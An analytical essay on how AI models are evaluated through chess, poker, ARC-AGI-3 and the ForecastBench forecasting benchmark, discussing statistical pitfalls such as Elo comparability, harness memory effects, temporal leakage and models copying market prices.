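It would be easy to conclude that the models without reasoning training merely failed to follow the instructions. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, which analyses about 38,000 matches in 30 text games, suggests a better way to read such results. It estimates a model's chance of avoiding a premature ending, such as a timeout or repeated invalid moves, separately from its chance of winning a valid game. The same split works for the chess averages:

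$$P(\text{win})=P(\text{finish})\times P(\text{win}\mid\text{finish})$$

Reasoning models finished 75.6% of their games and won 60% of those. The other models finished 28.1% and won about 2.5% of those. If the other models had finished the same share of games as the reasoning models and still won 2.5% of them, they would have won only about 2% of all their games. Instruction-following errors therefore explain most of their forfeits but very little of the gap in wins. The calculation is rough because the finished games come mostly from the models that were best at following instructions.

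GPT-4o, for example, followed the rules but played badly. It drew 27 of its 30 games, which lasted about 97 moves a side on average, and rarely managed to checkmate an opponent that wasn't trying to defend. o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 of its games, in about 20 moves a side.

DeepSeek-R1 came last among the 15 reasoning models because it forfeited 60% of its games, but it won 58% of those it finished, close to the reasoning models' average.

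Kolasani and colleagues also used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to estimate each player's chance of winning before and after every move. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the model's chance by at least 30 percentage points. By their formula, losing a queen for nothing from a level position lowers it by about 46 points, while losing a knight lowers it by 25, which is too little to count as a blunder. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. The difference between o4-mini's two settings is better evidence that written reasoning improves the choice of moves than the gap between the two models, because it compares a model with itself.

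The way a model receives information also matters, even when the game is the same. Putting the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt raised the score of o4-mini at low effort from 73% to 97%, counting a draw as half a win. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's to 87%. Each condition had only 30 games, so o4-mini's rise to 87% could easily be luck.

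### What an Elo rating means

Beating a random player says little about how a model would do against people. For that, Kolasani and colleagues estimated Elo ratings, which turn wins, draws and losses into a number that predicts future results. A player with rating R should, on average, score

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opp}}-R)/400}}$$

against an opponent rated R_opp, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91%.

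Kolasani and colleagues had the stronger models play a chess engine called Dragon 1 at several skill settings, rated from about 250 to about 1375. o3 at low effort earned a rating of about 758, which implies a score of 95% against the weakest setting, 51% against one rated 750, and 3% against the strongest. They describe 758 as slightly above the average on chess.com and far below a human master. They counted games that ended in technical failures such as timeouts, so the rating reflects o3's reliability as well as its chess skill.

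Elo ratings from different tests can't be compared directly. In *ChessArena*, another 2025 test, a player that moves at random has a rating of 1524, twice o3's figure here. *ChessArena* started every player at 1500, so its scale has a different zero point.

A model's rating can also change when other models join the pool. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so each scores 50%. After three near-copies of B are added, A beats four of its five opponents and C beats only one. A rises to the top and C drops, although neither plays differently. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* identifies this sensitivity to redundant entries as a weakness of Elo-based rating systems and proposes game-theoretic alternatives.

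### ChessArena and the value of practice

In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played more than 800 games of chess, usually with a list of legal moves. The pool also included a program that picks moves at random and Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at roughly the level of an average human on the site Lichess.

| Player | ChessArena rating |
|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 2220 |
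| o3 | 1948 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1819 |
| Qwen3-8B after chess training | 1776 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 |
| Random player | 1524 |
| Qwen3-8B before chess training | 1335 |

No language model beat Maia-1100. Some did worse than the random player, mainly because they forfeited games.

The study tested the same models with written reasoning allowed and with it banned. Allowing reasoning raised GPT-4.1's rating from 1583 to 1686 and DeepSeek-V3's from 1382 to 1553. But it hardly affected the quality of GPT-4.1's individual moves. On a fixed set of 1,000 positions, GPT-4.1 picked one of Stockfish's top three moves 25.0% of the time without reasoning and 25.9% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that banning reasoning severely impairs models' play, but that is too strong for GPT-4.1. Neither model has reasoning training, so this comparison concerns the older practice of letting a model write out its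 steps.

Models with reasoning training did better, but not uniformly. o3 picked a top-three move 58.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and DeepSeek-R1 32.7%, compared with 14.8% for random choice. On chess puzzles, where a model has to find every move of the solution, o3 solved 55.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0% and GPT-4.1 7.2%. Reasoning training alone doesn't seem to explain o3's lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also had it and scored much lower. OpenAI may have trained o3 on more chess, but nobody outside the company can check. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may also have cut some models off.

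DeepSeek-R1 identified legal moves almost perfectly but picked a strong move only about a third of the time. When asked for all the legal moves of a given piece, it found 98.4% of them, and 99.2% of the moves it listed were correct.

Chess training greatly improved the small Qwen model, which has 8 billion parameters and was initially worse than the random player. Liu and colleagues first trained it on written discussions of chess and selected games from their own contest. They then applied reinforcement learning with the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding each move according to Stockfish's evaluation. The model's rating rose by 441 points, to above that of the far larger GPT-4.1. The final rating is based on only 16 games, with a 95% interval from 1593 to 1959, but the share of the model's moves ranked in the top three also tripled, from 13.4% to 40.2%. The model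 did much worse without a list of legal moves, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on memorization. They also report gains outside chess.

### Fair chess with no written reasoning

In 2023, a language model played chess at a fair amateur level without writing out any reasoning. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the beginning of a game in standard chess notation and let it continue the text. The model had no reasoning training and wrote only moves. GPT-4o, a newer and generally more capable model, later won one game in 30 against an opponent that moved at random.

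Memory of complete games can't explain this, because most games soon reach a position that no training text contains. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁴⁷ possible chess positions. They say later analysis showed that the model relied on memorized patterns and did not genuinely reason. That may be right, but "pattern" could mean anything from a copied opening to a very good sense of which positions are dangerous.

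Liu and colleagues also describe a project in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Using the second kind of pattern, the network reached grandmaster strength without searching through future positions during play. Stockfish had already done the searching, and training compressed the results into the network's weights. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have learned a weaker version of the same thing from records of games whose human players had looked ahead.

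If so, good play still depends on search, but the system that chooses the move doesn't have to be the one that searched. This works only in games where good play is already on record. In a new kind of game, a model that relied entirely on compressing old records should do badly. Researchers could partly test this in chess by shuffling the back-row pieces in the starting position.

The finding also affects how to interpret LLM CHESS. Kolasani and colleagues note that many earlier reports of good chess came from models completing a game record, or from otherwise ideal prompts, while their test used a conversation with a menu of actions and no game record. A model without reasoning training may have learned a fair amount of chess that this format doesn't bring out. Part of reasoning models' lead may come from being better at applying their chess knowledge in an unfamiliar format, which is useful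 but different from planning further ahead.

### The Game Arena contests

The best-known public contests take place on Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions. o3 won the first event, a chess knockout on 4–7 August 2025. Chessdom lists eight entrants: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They played by text alone, without tools or any check that a move was legal before they submitted it.

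A knockout tournament is a poor measure of skill. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had at most four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. If there were no draws, a model that wins 60% of its games against another would win such a match outright only 48% of the time. The weaker model would win 18% of the time, and the remaining matches would be tied. The organisers therefore based their ranking on a separate contest in which every model played every other. Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, and the organisers later reported more than 40.

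*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings by February 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, describes a significant improvement over Gemini 2.5 and says that the models' visible thoughts cover piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. As with the maze experiments, such text is weak evidence of how a model picks its move.

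The same update added Werewolf, a game played entirely in conversation. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them by discussion and voting before the werewolves win. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that table too. Kelly says the two models identified mismatches between players' public claims and their votes, and used them to persuade teammates. Each model has to play both sides, so a high rating requires deceiving others as well as detecting deception. The rating also depends on teammates, because a villager can reason perfectly and still lose if the others vote for the wrong person.

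These contests show which commercial models beat which others, mostly reasoning models playing reasoning models. They say little about what reasoning training contributed.

### Poker, bargaining and very long games

Game Arena also added poker in February 2026, in the two-player form called heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Planning in poker differs from planning in chess because a poker player who always makes the best-looking move becomes predictable.

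Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets 100 more, either with a certain winner or with a worthless hand. The opponent can call, which means matching the bet to see the cards, and wins 200 chips if the bet was a bluff. If the probability of a bluff is p, calling gains 200p − 100(1 − p) chips on average, which is zero when p is one third. The opponent can safely fold every time if the bettor never bluffs, and should always call if the bettor bluffs more than a third of the time. At exactly one third, calling and folding do equally well on average. A good plan here assigns a probability to each action, and the player has to be able to act randomly in those proportions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

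*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed opponent that approximates such an equilibrium. This opponent beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Because luck makes poker results very noisy, the benchmark uses AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck without favouring either player and needs only a tenth as many hands to reach the same statistical confidence.

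In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 leading models played one another in 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. If the seats rotated evenly, each model played about 11,800 hands. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1131.8, but there was no fixed strong opponent, so the ratings only show how the models compare with one another.

The board game Diplomacy adds bargaining. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. Meta's 2022 program Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. Its language model handled the messages, while a separate planning program predicted the other players' orders and helped choose Cicero's. This is strong evidence that a language model can bargain as part of a larger system with a separate planner. Cicero came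 before reasoning models and doesn't show that one could do the planning itself.

A match in a strategy game such as Civilization can last hundreds of turns, and a badly placed city may not cause trouble until fifty turns later. The evidence from games of similar length is more anecdotal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and completed a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge ended. Early choices of cards affect much later fights, so a model can't finish such a game by handling each turn separately. But OpenAI, the model's developer, chose these individual successes and gave no count of failed attempts and no comparison with a model that lacks reasoning training.

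### Games whose rules the player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in which, unlike in chess or poker, players aren't told the rules or the aim. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then do it. PDDL problems don't test this ability to discover rules and goals. Some of the games include guards and moving patrols, but most of the difficulty comes from the unknown rules rather than from an intelligent opponent.

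The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains how it scores efficiency as well as success. If a person typically completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The test stops at that point. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that finishes only the first level gets 6.7% of the total score if it takes as many actions as the person, and 0.27% if it takes five times as many.

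At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could earn that score by completing an opening level or two slowly and with many mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although it had matched good conventional planners on competition problems. Those problems describe the world in full, and skill at finding long plans for them evidently didn't make the model good at working out how a world behaves without a description.

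Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that every person can. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and says it completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

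Some of this rise may come from practice on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the numbers that ARC puzzles assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbers. The foundation therefore made the 55 games used for these official scores harder than the public ones and different from them. This rules out memorized solutions, but not general practice in exploring grids of coloured cells.

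### What Astra's two scores show about memory

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games in September. The difference came from the harness, the part of the scaffold that passes the game to the model and controls what information the model retains.

Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies, an arrangement OpenAI complained about in July. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to work out the game again each time. It also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. That is about 42 screens, at 4,096 cells per screen and one character per cell, but a person takes about 50 actions to finish a single level of one public game. By the end of such a level, the model may no longer be able to see the start.

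OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarizing old history when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize responded, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, that it avoids settings specific to one provider in order to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at every level of reasoning effort:

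| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different tests and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the same standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

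The table suggests that much of the reasoning under the standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out. Under that harness, Astra's score rose by 45 points from low to maximum effort. Under the second harness, which let it keep its history, effort made almost no difference, and the runs at maximum effort cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. With effort set to "none", the model should have little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the second harness still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from keeping and summarizing the record of the game. The drop from "none" to "low" under the standard harness is harder to explain, and ARC Prize's post gives no explanation.

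Memory matters less in chess, because the board shows nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move. When Kolasani and colleagues gave models the previous moves, o4-mini's score rose by only three points and Grok 3 Mini's by 13, on 30 games each. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen doesn't show what a button did twenty moves ago or which theory of the game has already failed. A model that plans very well from what it knows could still fail because the harness keeps discarding what it has learned. Astra's 62.7% therefore understates how well it can plan with a normal working memory, while the 99.9% reflects both the model and OpenAI's method of managing its memory. People remember what they learn as they play, so the second condition is closer to theirs.

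With its history preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what actually happened. It built search algorithms and planners across the games. People can read these programs to check whether they search through possible futures, instead of guessing from the style of the model's reasoning. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and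 its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

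## Forecasting real events: ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

Forecasters usually can't experiment to find out what they don't know, as a player in ARC-AGI-3 can by pressing an unfamiliar button. Someone who estimates in March the probability that a ceasefire will hold until December has no full description of the world or of the rules by which it changes, and making the estimate changes nothing. No validator can check the forecast when it is made, so the only test is to wait for the outcomes of enough questions that luck averages out.

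The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock reported in 2005 that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Ten years later, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a small group of people with real forecasting skill, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose benchmark, ForecastBench, is the source of most claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters.

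### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a house buyer will sign by the end of June, and the buyer does, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the buyer signs.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast probability and p is the true probability. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 80% scores 0.22, and 100% scores 0.30. An error of ten percentage points therefore raises the average score by only 0.01, while the 80% forecast scores either 0.04 or 0.64 on a single question. A forecaster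 who says 70% would need roughly 340 such questions before their lead over one who says 80% was twice its standard error.

A leaderboard can weaken the incentive for forecasters to report the probabilities they believe, because ranking first matters more than having a good average score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. If two presidential candidates seem equally likely to win, the forecaster can assume that one of them will and base every other forecast on that assumption. Half the time the assumption will be right and the forecasts will score extremely well, so this strategy is much more likely to top the leaderboard than honest forecasting.

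In March 2026 ForecastBench began publishing its scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

### Why the questions have to be about the future

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers test models on events that have already happened and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers still reach the models in several ways.

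One problem is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. Replies can be graded only if the questions have already been settled, so a model that knows the test date can sometimes infer the answer. For example, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that Queen Elizabeth II didn't live to 100, because she would have reached that age only in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had answers that followed from the test date, as did at least 10% in another. Questions that a program writes from old news stories are worse, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of one such set right.

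Date-limited searches can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff doesn't guarantee that it has no information about later events either. GPT-4o first answered that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, but it gave the date when a prompt gave it a knowledge cutoff one month later. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.

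Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can suggest that it memorized answers when it didn't. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a check of this type to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four models failed because they did better on the earlier questions, even though they couldn't have memorized the answers. They did better because training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods. A better check looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, because memorized outcomes stop there while the legitimate benefit of training data fades gradually. This check found no significant leakage in five models that the simple comparison had flagged.

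Small leaks matter because the score squares the forecast's error. If a model forecasts 60% without leaked information and the event happens, its score is 0.16. If a half-remembered headline moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score improves to 0.04, three quarters of the way to a perfect 0. This is a good reason for caution about tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, for example, lists a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, but does not treat such results as conclusive.

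### How ForecastBench compares people and models

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an automated benchmark that releases a new set of questions every two weeks, all about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. A recent set has 500 questions, half taken from prediction markets and half generated from datasets.

A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The forecaster gives a separate probability for each of several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from forecasting sites. The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight.

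ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools, extra training or access to the market price. The tournament leaderboard allows any scaffold and provides the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. New entries appear on these leaderboards after 50 days. Until then, they can appear on a preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions.

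The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's models answer different ones, so their raw Brier scores aren't directly comparable. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, that estimate is the squared error of the market price. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the market's squared error was 0.16. A forecaster who said 80% had a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.12 better.

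Dataset questions have no market price, so the estimate relies on a chain of forecasters, each of whom answered some of the same questions as the next. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model scores 0.13. A year later, the old model scores 0.16 on a new set and a new model scores 0.12. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.03 and the new model beat it by 0.04, so the new model is estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although they had no questions in common.

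The old model is the weak point because its knowledge has aged by a year. If it would have scored 0.14 on the new set with fresh knowledge, the new model is really 0.01 behind the superforecasters. ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding models more than a year past their training cutoff when it estimates difficulty. In the institute's simulations, rankings from the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment improves the rankings, but it can easily be wrong by the small amounts now at issue.

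### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

In the original ForecastBench study, Karger and colleagues had 17 models, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001). Even with news searches and the market price, the best models were only about as accurate as the public's median forecast.

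*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led in October 2025, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. The public median had dropped from second place to 22nd. A linear extrapolation of the trend had models matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

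The best model was GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning training. It led on market questions, while the reasoning model o3 led the other models on dataset questions.

In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the gap between superforecasters and the best models at 0.017 in January 2026. Two outside entries tied for second place, behind the superforecasters. xAI gave a preview of Grok 4.20 its usual search tools and a Python interpreter, and averaged eight forecasts. The start-up Cassi used a scaffold that broke each question into sub-questions, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from o3 and GPT-5, and passed their reasoning to another model for a final answer. Grok's score was 0.102, no better than GPT-4.5's in October. The gap shrank because the superforecasters' score had worsened to about 0.085, presumably as more questions resolved.

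Over the spring, how models compared with superforecasters depended on the leaderboard. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April as more questions resolved. On the tournament leaderboard, the superforecasters still led on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's newest system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries were above them on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute also tested whether each leading entry's overall score differed from the superforecasters' score. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's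 entry. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 41% of the time.

None of these values rules out a modest human lead, because a test can miss a real difference when there is too little data, and the superforecasters' market score rests on just 57 resolved questions. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. By about September, according to Harford, the superforecasters had an overall index of 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and models without special tuning a little over 61.

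Some informed sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the answer, but he had been willing to publish the opposite view.

### Copying the market price

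GPT-4.5's lead on market questions in October 2025 came mostly from repeating the market price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues called this a shortcut that works because markets are accurate, but that reveals little about the model. Paleka and colleagues had warned of the same circularity, since a model that copies people's forecasts will match them.

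The obvious comparison is then with a program that copies every price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 resolved market forecasts, works out what such a program would score:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
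| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's leading system | 76.6 |

A typical model given the market price forecasts less accurately than it would by repeating that price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after a standard correction for the chance that a few of so many entries would look good by luck.

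Tested individually, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to read both results without the correction, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it ranked high on largely the same questions.

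The statistical test compared entries with the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were "handed" in the prompt. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084), which made it harder to beat. Cassi and the superforecasters would look somewhat better against the older price. Most entries would still look poor, because 204 of the 273 on the published leaderboard scored no higher than a forecaster that simply copied that price.

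A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would agree with it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". It might be fairer to measure how much information each forecaster adds to the price. *Beyond Brier* tried this over 25 rounds and found it too noisy to rank forecasters. Rankings from random halves of the questions had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

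Dominus also explains why the superforecasters' market index in the table fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and couldn't change. ForecastBench subtracts difficulty from each score and then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average rose by more than a third. The superforecasters' lead over the market was the same in both months, so the drop doesn't reflect a change in their skill, and indexes from different months can't be compared.

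### How much did reasoning training contribute?

ForecastBench has never compared one model with and without reasoning training, so it can only offer hints about what the training does. GPT-4.5's first place mostly reflects how well it copied, so it is little evidence that reasoning training is worthless for forecasting. o3's lead on dataset questions is a more useful hint that the training helps. One such question, about riots in the Philippines, gives the recent figure and requires a sensible estimate of how much such figures vary, which is close to the quantitative problems that reasoning models are trained on. But o3 also differed from its rivals in other ways, so its lead may not be due to reasoning training.

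The baseline board better shows progress in the models themselves, because models can't see the market price there. Scores on its market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice the rate on the tournament board. That rate includes every change between generations of models. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board.

A newer test suggests that on many questions models are limited by a lack of information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with an index of 55.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3. These models were barely better than a coin flip, although they are far stronger at mathematics than any model available in 2024. With access to pages published before that date,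 Astra's score rose to 58.4. On 54 questions that matched a contract on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, even though their tools excluded prediction-market sites.

A model's score without search was a poor predictor of how much it would gain from searching. The number of pages it read predicted the gain much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points, while Kimi K3 was among the heaviest readers and gained 5.8. The totals need caution because the test used past events, and the question writers could see some of the outcomes. The screening for later news seems to have worked, though, since an archive of pages captured before July, which can't contain such news, produced about four fifths of the improvement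 by itself.

That makes sense given what the models practised on. A competition problem in mathematics contains everything needed to solve it, so longer reasoning can find the answer, but a question about interest rates doesn't include the central bank's latest vote. Reasoning training might still help a model decide what to look up and how to weigh it, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues found models trusting a rumour on social media over a newer official statement, and applying one coin's production schedule to a different coin. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search.

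Scaffolds also account for part of the recent gains. Cassi's January system used o3 and GPT-5 and beat each model alone. In one step, a model reviewed any forecast far from the market price. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

### Was the comparison fair?

The most persistent critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has money at stake. Its objections concern the questions and the people.

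Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, argues that dataset questions favour models because they have long records, clear base rates and quick feedback. The templates are also public now, so developers can prepare for questions that the superforecasters saw for the first time. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage at looking up data, so it strongly emphasized Cassi's result on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the July announcement, replies that many market questions are data questions too. One of the institute's own examples is whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record, and climate records provide much of the answer.

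Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, and its written reasons show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It cites the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. Superforecasters had put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. One meeting is weak evidence, because a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064, close to the perfect score of 0.

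ForecastBench mostly leaves out conditional questions, those about what would happen *if* something else did, and this is its most important gap for planning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the institute's staff, reports that the institute tried such questions about a year earlier and that the models did significantly worse on them. The staff expected steady improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters.

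Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because it doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. For example, house sales might fall through more often when the buyer orders a second survey, but only because worried buyers are more likely both to order one and to pull out. To study this problem, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

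Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment says they worked mostly alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update, although randomized trials have shown that teams beat individuals. It also says about eight people answered each question, half the number it would use for even a small commission. The results would therefore tend to understate what superforecasters can do.

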